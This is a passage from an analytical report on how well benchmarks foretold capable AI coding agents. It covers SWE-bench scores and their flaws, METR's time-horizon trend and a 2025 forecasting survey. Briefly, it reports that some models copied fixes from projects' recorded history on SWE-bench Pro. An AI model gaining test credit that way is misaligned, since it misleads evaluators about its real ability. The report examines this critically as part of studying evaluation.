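The evidence against agents was strongest in January 2025. Readers of Answer.AI's report had good reason to keep using tools like Cursor then, but this would not remain true for years. Users could change their minds about agents before the agents became much more reliable. In April, the engineer who had tested Devin at Liquid AI wrote in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) that such agents still failed when complexity increased slightly. He nonetheless compared Devin to having three to five interns per engineer and had started paying $500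 a month to use it on his own projects.

Under the half-life formula, an agent that completes 15% of a set of equally long tasks will complete half of them once its time horizon is 2.7 times as long. At seven months per doubling, that would take about ten months, or from January to November 2025. This estimate is rough because the actual tasks differed in length and difficulty, and sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of 3 to 16 months. Even 16 months would end in mid-2026, much sooner than Answer.AI's account would have led most readers to expect. Nobody could do this calculation in January, because METR didn't publish the seven-month figure until March.

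## Scores on SWE-bench

The two trials of Devin covered only 30 tasks, enough to show that it usually failed but not how fast agents were improving. Measuring progress requires a fixed set of problems that many teams can run, which SWE-bench had provided since October 2023. Its scores became the most widely quoted evidence that AI systems could repair real software. From early on, they correctly suggested that agents were improving, but forecasts based on them were too early about when agents would become capable, and the scores were weak evidence of how well agents could do work that takes hours.

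### How an item is built and scored

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 items.

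For each item, the model gets the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the project's code as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average. It must produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the human fix and passed after it. The other passed both times, and shows whether the patch has broken something else. The item counts as resolved only if every test passes. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes an item that Devin failed because it added a feature to several of a library's datasets but missed two.

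The tests come from the same pull request as the human fix, so a correct patch that differs from it in some detail can fail. Most of the human fixes are small. They change an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files, and a few very large ones raise the average.

### The record, set by set

SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the more self-contained items from the full set, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 screened items. Scores on the full set and the two subsets aren't comparable. The later scores in this table come from the public leaderboard and developers' announcements.

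| Date | Set | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full | 1.96% | Claude 2, one attempt without tools |
| March 2024 | Full (570 items) | 13.86% | Devin |
| May 2024 | Full | 12.47% | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo |
| August 2024 | Full | 20% | Best agent on the leaderboard |
| End of 2024 | Full | 29.38% | Best agent on the leaderboard |
| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% | GPT-4o with an open-source scaffold |
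| December 2024 | Verified | 55% | Best agent on the leaderboard |
| December 2024 | Verified | 71.7% | o3, as claimed by OpenAI before its release |
| August 2025 | Verified | 74.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| November 2025 | Verified | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The apparent dip in scores after Devin is probably noise. Devin attempted a sample of 570 items, with 45 minutes for each, and solved 79. Given sampling error alone, its rate on the full set could be anywhere from about 11% to 17%, a range that includes SWE-agent's score.

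The jump in scores from the full set to Verified was much larger and did not come from better agents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, with the same scaffold, solved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. Plotting 13.86%, 20% and 33.2% as one series would have shown a surge in the summer of 2024 that came mostly from the change of questions.

Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 no way to search the project or run code when it scored 1.96%. A separate program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its patch in one go. Given exactly the files that the human fix had touched, Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the issues. Given more files from the search program, it fell from 1.96% to 1.22% as the text allowance grew from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A careful reader could have noticed in October 2023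 that the model was having trouble finding the faulty code, and that a tool for exploring the project might help.

### How much the scaffold added

GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the full set when it wrote patches in one go, and 12.47% when Yang and colleagues ran it inside SWE-agent. The scaffold multiplied the same model's score by about 9.5. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo without tools but gained less from SWE-agent, rising from 3.79% to 10.46%. A solved issue cost $1.59 on average with GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent, compared with $0.13 for a single answer.

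To find out which parts of the scaffold mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one at a time and reran the 300 items of Lite, on which the complete agent scored 18%. Without its special editing command, the agent scored 10.3%. It scored 12.7% when it saw whole files instead of 100 lines at a time, and 15% when it kept the full output of every earlier command. With a search tool modelled on those in ordinary code editors, which showed matches one by one, it scored 12%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool. When a search returned many matches, the agent tended to page through every one, which could use up its budget or its context window.

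According to OpenAI, GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite by August 2024 ranged from 2.7% with an early one-shot set-up to 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. This tenfold range was public 16 months before the reference date. A model's score on release was therefore a lower bound on what it could achieve, since other people would later build better software around it.

Scaffolds still affected scores in 2025. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with Epoch's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's report, which used a different scaffold. Differences between two models' published scores may therefore come mostly from the scaffolds.

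### Two forecasts from two points each

A percentage can't rise in a straight line for long, because it stops at 100. One remedy is to convert it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share solved divided by the share unsolved:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On the log-odds scale, a score of 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 1.39. A straight line on this scale is an S-shaped curve in percentages, which rises slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Two scores with known dates determine the line. Dividing the remaining distance to 80% by the monthly gain, both in log-odds, gives the number of months until the line reaches 80%.

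| | Earlier score | Later score | Gain per month | Distance to 80% | Months to go | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | −3.91 (October 2023) | −1.83 (March 2024) | 0.417 | 3.21 | 7.7 | November 2024 |
| Verified | −0.70 (August 2024) | 0.20 (December 2024) | 0.225 | 1.19 | 5.3 | May 2025 |

Both forecasts were too early. The full-set line gives a score of about 87% for December 2024, when the best agent scored 29.38%. The top score on Verified passed 80% in November 2025, six months after the forecast date. Replacing 55% with the 71.7% that OpenAI claimed for o3 would have changed the forecast date for 80% to January 2025.

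The full-set forecast failed mainly because its two points measured different things. Claude 2 had one attempt without tools, while Devin could search, run code and try again. Their scores differ by 2.09 in log-odds, but SWE-agent alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 2.37, so a scaffold can account for the whole supposed trend. The field could switch from one-shot answers to agents only once. From March to December 2024, when both scores came from agents, the full-set score rose by 0.95 in nine months, about a quarter of the earlier pace. Switching from the full set to Verified raised GPT-4o's score by 0.96, as much as those nine months of progress.

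The Verified forecast has a milder version of the same fault. OpenAI's August figure was for one model with freely available scaffolds, while the December figure was the best score by any team. On the full set that August, the best agent scored 20% and GPT-4o scored 16%. If the same gap in log-odds held on Verified, the best agent would have scored about 39% in August. A straight line from there to 55% in December reaches 80% in July 2025 instead of May.

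The line also assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%, but some of the items are faulty. OpenAI's later audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 are, which would leave a practical ceiling of about 84%. With that ceiling as the maximum, the original August and December scores give a forecast of September 2025. Making both corrections moves the forecast to the end of December 2025, a month after the score passed 80%. But the audit didn't exist in 2024, and a forecaster who can choose corrections afterwards can arrive at almost any date, so the corrections help explain the error but don't make the method reliable.

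Even excluding the score claimed for o3, progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed after December 2024 to about half its earlier pace on the log-odds scale. With o3 included, the headline score rose only about three points between December 2024 and August 2025. Coding products changed quickly in the same months, with the release of Claude Code, Codex CLI and the cloud version of Codex. The benchmark was approaching saturation, the point at which scores near a test's ceiling no longer distinguish between models.

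### Mostly small repairs in Python

The annotators who screened Verified also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. They rated 196 of the 500 items at under 15 minutes and 45 at more than an hour. An agent that solved every item except those 45 would score 91%, so a score of 80% does not show that an agent can complete any task that takes more than an hour.

These estimates may be low. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix four of the items rated under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four items are too few to rescale the whole set. The amount of code still suggests small jobs, with an average of five changed lines in the shortest category and 14 in the next. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, count 161 items that need only one or two changed lines.

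Nearly half of the items come from one project, the web framework Django, and five projects supply more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% as bug fixes. The screening removed issues with vague descriptions to keep the tests fair, but such descriptions are part of ordinary programming work. Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that agents could fix small and medium issues in Python projects. That is a fair reading, and the ability it describes is much narrower than the one that arrived in December 2025.

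### Faulty items

One item in the full SWE-bench set comes from a complaint that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning with specific wording that the maintainers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see, so even an agent that understood the problem perfectly would have almost no chance of passing.

To remove items like this, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers and had three of them check each of 1,699 items. It discarded the 68.3% of items in which at least one of the three found a serious problem. Some faulty items remained. In June 2025, Brand and Denain closely examined 40 of the 85 Verified items that none of the five best systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the set was faulty.

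*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a valid patch that uses another name fails. In another, the issue describes one bug, but the tests cover three. The audit covered only items that were difficult for o3, so the share of faulty items in the rest of the benchmark is unknown.

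Tests can also be too lenient. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the vendor Tessl, cites a study in which 7.8% of patches counted as solutions failed tests that the developers had written, and another that puts the rate of solutions leaked in the issue text at about 33%. Brand and Denain reject the second complaint because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix. They have a point, although an agent that copies a suggested fix has an easier task than one that must find its own. Maintainers also reject many patches that pass the tests, which is a separate problem and a larger one for anyone hoping to use the code.

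### Remembered answers

The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their code, issues and fixes are likely to be in the text that models learn from. Cognition acknowledged this risk, known as contamination, for Devin in March 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it for large models generally in August 2024. Cognition also deleted later versions of the code from Devin's copy and read through its successful runs to check that Devin had not found the answers online.

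In its 2026 audit, OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to try to get them to recall specific items. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem for at least some items. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one when given only the item's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning correctly stated that Django had added the setting around version 4.1.

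Those 31 items are 6.2% of the set. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 items. Memory could therefore account for the whole rise, but it may account for less, because earlier models may have solved some of the 31 too.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) later estimated how much familiarity helps by disguising the projects. They renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The bugs and tests stayed the same, but the scores of four models dropped by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused most of the drop. To check whether the disguise simply made the work harder, they tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues newer than the model, and it solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This is weak evidence, since it involves one small model that solved only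 19 issues. The experiment still supports the view that part of a high score on Verified comes from already knowing the projects. A programmer who has worked on Django also fixes Django bugs faster, so this isn't quite cheating, but most professional code is private and no model has seen it.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that others stop too. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

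### SWE-bench Pro

As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI published in September 2025. Deng and colleagues designed it to avoid the known faults. Each fix changes at least 10 lines, and on average 107 lines across 4.1 files. People rewrote the issues, added a list of requirements, and specified the function names that the tests expect. To limit contamination, the researchers used public projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, along with private code bought from start-ups. Of the 1,865 items, 731 are public.

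The best score on the public items at launch in September 2025, three months before the reference date, was about 23%. This understated what agents could do at the time, so it was not good evidence that they were far from handling substantial changes. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5, which was already on sale at launch, scored 41.8% on the same 731 items. The difference presumably comes from how the researchers set up the runs.

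The paper's results on private code are lower. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, scored 17.8%, and GPT-5 scored 15.7%. This may mean that the public items are contaminated after all, or that start-ups' code is harder to work with.

Pro then followed the same course as Verified, but faster. By July 2026, when OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated review judged 27.4% of the public items broken, and its human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. If about 30% are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed some of the broken ones, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models,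 had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded history.

### Whether the flaws cancel the signal

A sceptic could argue that these scores never deserved attention because the repairs were small, the tests were unreliable, the scaffolds varied and the models had seen the answers. OpenAI concluded in 2026 that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability.

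But the flaws don't all affect scores in the same direction. Tests that reject correct patches lower every agent's score, so they can hide progress but can't explain a rise. Remembered answers raise scores, but they can't explain SWE-agent's result, because GPT-4 Turbo had the same training in both set-ups and still went from 1.31% to 12.47%. Memory also seems to have mattered less at the start. Jimenez and colleagues found that Claude 2, given the right files, solved 4.87% of issues from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. The rise during 2024 was real, and it was a mistake to dismiss it because the benchmark was imperfect.

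Scepticism about the scores is better justified for 2025. The headline score rose about nine points, from the 71.7% claimed for o3 to 80.9% in November 2025. Scores fell by 6 to 14 points in the disguise experiment, though it used different models. Familiarity could plausibly account for a gain of nine points, so the gain alone can't establish that agents improved that year. They did improve, but the evidence has to come from other measurements, preferably on longer tasks.

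### Lead time

The October 2023 score came 26 months before the reference date, but a single score can't show a trend. Devin's result in March 2024, 21 months before the reference date, was the first sign of improvement, and SWE-agent confirmed it two months later with code that anyone could run. By then, a reader knew that agents were improving quickly from a very low base, and that much of the gain came from giving an existing model better tools. They had no sound basis for predicting when agents would become capable, and the obvious calculation gave a date a year too early.

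The signal was much better by December 2024, 12 months before agents became capable. Two scores on the same screened items implied that agents would soon fix most small, well-described Python bugs, and the forecast of May 2025 was wrong by only six months. The scores did not show how soon agents could do a job that takes an afternoon. Anyone who waited for Verified to reach 80% before reacting had about a month's warning, and OpenAI's announcement that the benchmark was no longer useful came two months after agents became capable.

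## Tasks timed against human programmers

Unlike SWE-bench scores, METR's time horizons could indicate how soon agents would manage an afternoon's work, because they measure ability by the length of the task. To estimate them, METR timed people on tasks lasting from one second to about 30 hours and ran models on the same tasks. It published the trend in time horizons in March 2025, nine months before the reference date.

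### From a stopwatch to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, used 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, supplied 97. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research tasks that take about eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps of 30 seconds or less, which METR wrote so it could also measure models too weak for the longer tasks.

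| Time for a person | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Infer from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the script |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors |

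METR then paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR staff timed the very short steps. The timing took over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours in total.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable timing. RE-Bench instead gave everyone eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours.

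Each model had about eight attempts at each task, in a simple scaffold that let it run Python and command-line instructions. A program scored the attempts, and METR turned any partial score into a pass or a fail. Longer tasks were harder for the models too. Across tasks, the logarithm of the human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. METR therefore fitted each model with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

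P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50% whatever the value of β.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 paper, had a 50% time horizon (h) of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon of 15 minutes implies a slope (β) of about 1. With these values, the curve predicts a 66% chance of success on a half-hour task, 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task. The model passed only 4% of its runs on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, so the curve is a summary and can be well off at a particular length.

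A horizon of an hour refers to the amount of human work the agent replaces, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The trend published in March 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, and the points fell close to a straight line. Its slope implied that the 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days. A later version of the paper, which added OpenAI's o3, put the doubling time for the 50% horizons at 207 days.

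The same data showed a faster trend among models released in 2024 alone, with a doubling time of 104 days. Kwa and colleagues warned that this might be noise, and *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary, notes that only six data points supported it. *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, the announcement of the paper, also reported a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified. That figure is less reliable because the annotators' low time estimates for the easiest fixes make weak models look weaker, which exaggerates growth.

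Kwa and colleagues gave an argument for each growth rate continuing. Developers had recently begun to train models to act as agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. Growth would stay fast if that training had much further to go, but would fall back towards the older rate if developers had already made the easy gains. Kwa and colleagues leaned towards faster growth but made the seven-month doubling their headline result.

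### The series as of January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software and remeasured 14 models. This table gives both sets of estimates, in minutes, as METR published them that January.

| Model | Released | Enlarged suite | 95% interval | Original suite |
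|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 | 56 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 289 |

The two columns use separate scales. GPT-4 looks weaker on the enlarged suite and newer models look stronger, so growth looks faster. For models released since 2023, METR's estimated doubling time is 165 days on the original suite and 131 on the enlarged one. For models released since 2024, it is 109 days on the original and 89 on the enlarged one. The long-run estimate stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR carried over the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, in which case part of the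 apparent acceleration is due to the change in tasks.

All of these figures also predate 3 March 2026, when METR removed the effect of a term in its fitting program that had made every curve slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, still above four hours. But o3's horizon was only one minute over two hours, so almost any cut would put it below.

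### A backtest from GPT-4

On the enlarged suite, GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was 3.5 minutes. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have reached two hours in early February 2026, after 5.1 doublings (a factor of 34) over 1,056 days. One more doubling would have brought it to four hours in late August 2026. Models reached two hours in April 2025 and four hours in November 2025, about nine months sooner each time.

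However, the 207-day doubling time comes from the original suite, but this calculation takes its starting point from a different one. Starting from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes on the original suite is more consistent, and it makes the trend line much more accurate.

| | Line reaches it | Model that reached it | Line late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, enlarged suite | February 2026 | o3, April 2025 | 9 to 10 months |
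| Four hours, enlarged suite | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Two hours, original suite | September 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 months |
| Four hours, original suite | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |

The March correction would probably shrink the nine-month gaps as well. It raises the horizons of weak models, which makes the line's dates earlier, and if it put o3 below two hours, GPT-5 would be the first model past that mark, four months later. GPT-4's interval is also wide, with a top more than four times its bottom, equal to about 14 months of growth at 207 days per doubling. Errors partly cancel when the same tasks make every model look better or worse, but a two-month gap is still too small to distinguish from zero.

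The slope also reflects some hindsight, because the 207-day doubling time comes from data that run to April 2025. Refitting the line to the original suite's figures for older models removes that hindsight. The early values come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a teaching site, and the 2024 values from Kwa and colleagues. A least-squares line through the models released by the end of 2023 gives a doubling time of roughly 215 to 220 days, and adding the 2024 models leaves it in that range. Starting from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes, a 220-day doubling time reaches two hours in November 2025 and four hours at the end of June 2026. An observer with those measurements at the end of 2023 could have predicted four-hour horizons two and a half years ahead, with a date about seven months too late.

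Nobody had those measurements in 2023. The refit shows that the long-run slope did not depend on the later models. It also shows why the line predicted progress later than it happened. The slope was set mostly by models from before 2024, and growth was faster after that.

### Why the trend came out in 2025

The idea of measuring AI by the length of human tasks was several years old by then. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher forecasting transformative AI, related the computing power needed for training to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks an AI would have to do. Joe Carlsmith used the same framework, as Kwa and colleagues recount. Richard Ngo's t-AGI, proposed in 2023, is closer to METR's measure. It is the time horizon within which a system outperforms most human experts at most tasks, a higher standard than METR's, which requires success only half the time on a particular set of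 tasks. None of these proposals measured actual models.

In August 2024, a year after the ARC Evals report, METR published an update on its capability tests, which compared agents with people working under a time limit. In March 2025 it published a trend in agents' time horizons, meaning the length of tasks they could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

The delay had at least two causes. Human timings were expensive, and there were too few models from 2023 and 2024. Before the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues had measured nine models from those two years on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks alone. Horizons doubled about every six months, but only two of the models came from 2023, the error bars were very wide, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. The team judged that no extrapolation from these data would be robust. It wrote the 66 very short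 tasks to extend the series back to GPT-2, released in 2019, and the longer series was consistent with the shorter one.

Waiting was sound practice, since a line through two years of data could have been badly wrong. But the exploratory estimate of six months was close to what METR eventually published, and if it had appeared with its error bars around the end of 2024, readers would have had perhaps three more months of warning. Publishing any earlier would have required someone to pay for the human timings sooner.

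### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, which included the time horizons of the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* adds that the confidence intervals are too wide to separate models that users can easily tell apart, such as GPT-4 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024.

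METR concedes most of this. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors said the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says its author doesn't know whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR also found that changing only the test software moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured horizon from 122 minutes to 164 on the same tasks.

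METR's defence is that the slope of the trend matters more than any one model's position on it. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so an error of a factor of two at one point barely changes the slope. This is a good defence of the claim that horizons grow exponentially, but a much weaker one for forecasts that date an event to within a few months. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving every horizon would delay any forecast by one doubling, or about seven months. That delay matters little in a ten-year forecast, but it is most of the notice that the trend gave before December 2025.

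There is some evidence against the worry that models were trained on the test tasks. METR recalculated the horizons using only the tasks it had kept private, and most 50% figures moved by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of public tasks from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the model is simply strong at that kind of optimisation problem.

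### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar code

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as having no way to check an answer or needing to coordinate with others in real time, to see how much the tidiness of METR's tasks matters. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. They judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each extra point went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict.

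However, agents improved at the same pace on the messier tasks as on the tidy ones. Success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between the start of 2023 and May 2025. If that holds for real work, messiness delays the arrival of useful agents without changing the rate of progress. But METR could not test the messiest work, because it had no tasks like that.

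A second difference is that the people METR timed did not know the code. To measure the effect of this, METR compared the contractors' times with those of the maintainers on five issues from one of its own projects. On the issues where it had both times, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, adding simple comments across ten Python files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. None of the models completed it in about 30 runs. Overall, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

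METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. The time horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025 could have meant an hour of work or less for a programmer who knows the project well. This conversion is very uncertain because it is based on a few short jobs, where getting to know the project takes up most of the time. The gap is presumably smaller on longer jobs.

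Time horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The software trend was the right one for predicting coding agents but a poor guide to AI in general.

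### Guessed human times

METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the length of the other 26. METR later calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

Errors of that size do not average out at the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. The horizons of the best models are therefore probably inflated. METR tried two remedies. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other adds more noise, measures how the horizon responds, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to under eight, although METR stresses that this result is very uncertain.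 The adjustment made little difference to any model before Opus 4.5, so most of the 2025 estimates barely change.

Another bias runs in the opposite direction and understates the models' abilities. METR measures a task's length using only the attempts in which a person succeeded, so a "four-hour task" is one that took successful people four hours, and many people failed at it. On long tasks, often fewer than half succeeded, and leaving out the failures makes those tasks look shorter than they are. When Kwa and colleagues applied their own method to the people, the human time horizon came out at about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours. The team considers this figure artificially low because its bonuses encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task.

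METR's reply is again about the slope, which hardly changed when it added random noise to the human times. But METR also reports a colleague's objection that consistent errors are the bigger concern. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025, the part of the curve that matters most here.

### The ceiling in 2026

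A test can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails enough of its tasks. The enlarged suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and by early 2026 the best models were passing many of its longest ones. Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours, but other reasonable ways of fitting the curve to the same data lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated a month after its release.

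METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had no figures then for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it cautions that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. METR needs longer tasks, but checking each one takes days of skilled human work. Its measure could therefore track agents until they became capable, but began to lose precision within a few months of that point.

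### Lead time

The trend became public in March 2025, which gives it a lead time of nine months. A reader that month could have projected when horizons would pass four hours by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and applying the paper's two growth rates. Doubling every 212 days gives late April 2026, and doubling every 104 days, the rate that fitted the 2024 models, gives September 2025. Opus 4.5 passed four hours in November 2025, within that range and closer to the earlier date.

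The forecast's range was useful, but readers also had to know that four hours was the task length to watch. That was hard to judge because the conversion between a newcomer's time and a maintainer's was uncertain. Choosing eight hours instead would have added three and a half to seven months to the forecast.

Later measurements did little to narrow the range of forecasts before the change came. In August 2025, four months before it, METR published a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The slow trend line predicted 1 hour 41 minutes for that date and the fast one 2 hours 56 minutes, and both fell within the interval around the measurement. METR published its figure for Opus 4.5, the first above four hours, on 19 December 2025, when programmers were already reporting the change themselves.

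## Forecasts put on record, and how they turned out

Readers could work out a date from METR's trend, and the slow and fast lines gave dates about seven months apart. Some people had already made numerical forecasts with deadlines, which anyone could check afterwards. The largest set of such forecasts for 2025 came from AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, which ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025.

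### What 421 forecasters expected

AI Digest found its 421 respondents mostly through its posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI reviewed the results and described the respondents as fairly junior, with strong views. Of the 73% who reported some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would cause an outcome as bad as human extinction. These respondents were likely to expect faster progress than most other groups would.

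Every respondent gave a median estimate for each question they answered, and the group's forecast is the median of those estimates. "Annualised revenue" means one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Level shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
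| Cybench, security contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs done through a computer's screen | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents also gave a 65% chance, correctly, that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for model autonomy from low to medium.

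The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because two thirds of the forecasters made their predictions after OpenAI announced o3. The announcement came while the survey was open and claimed a FrontierMath score of 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) points out that this was already above the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) counts 138 people on the survey's leaderboard who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it.

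### Why the benchmark forecasts came close

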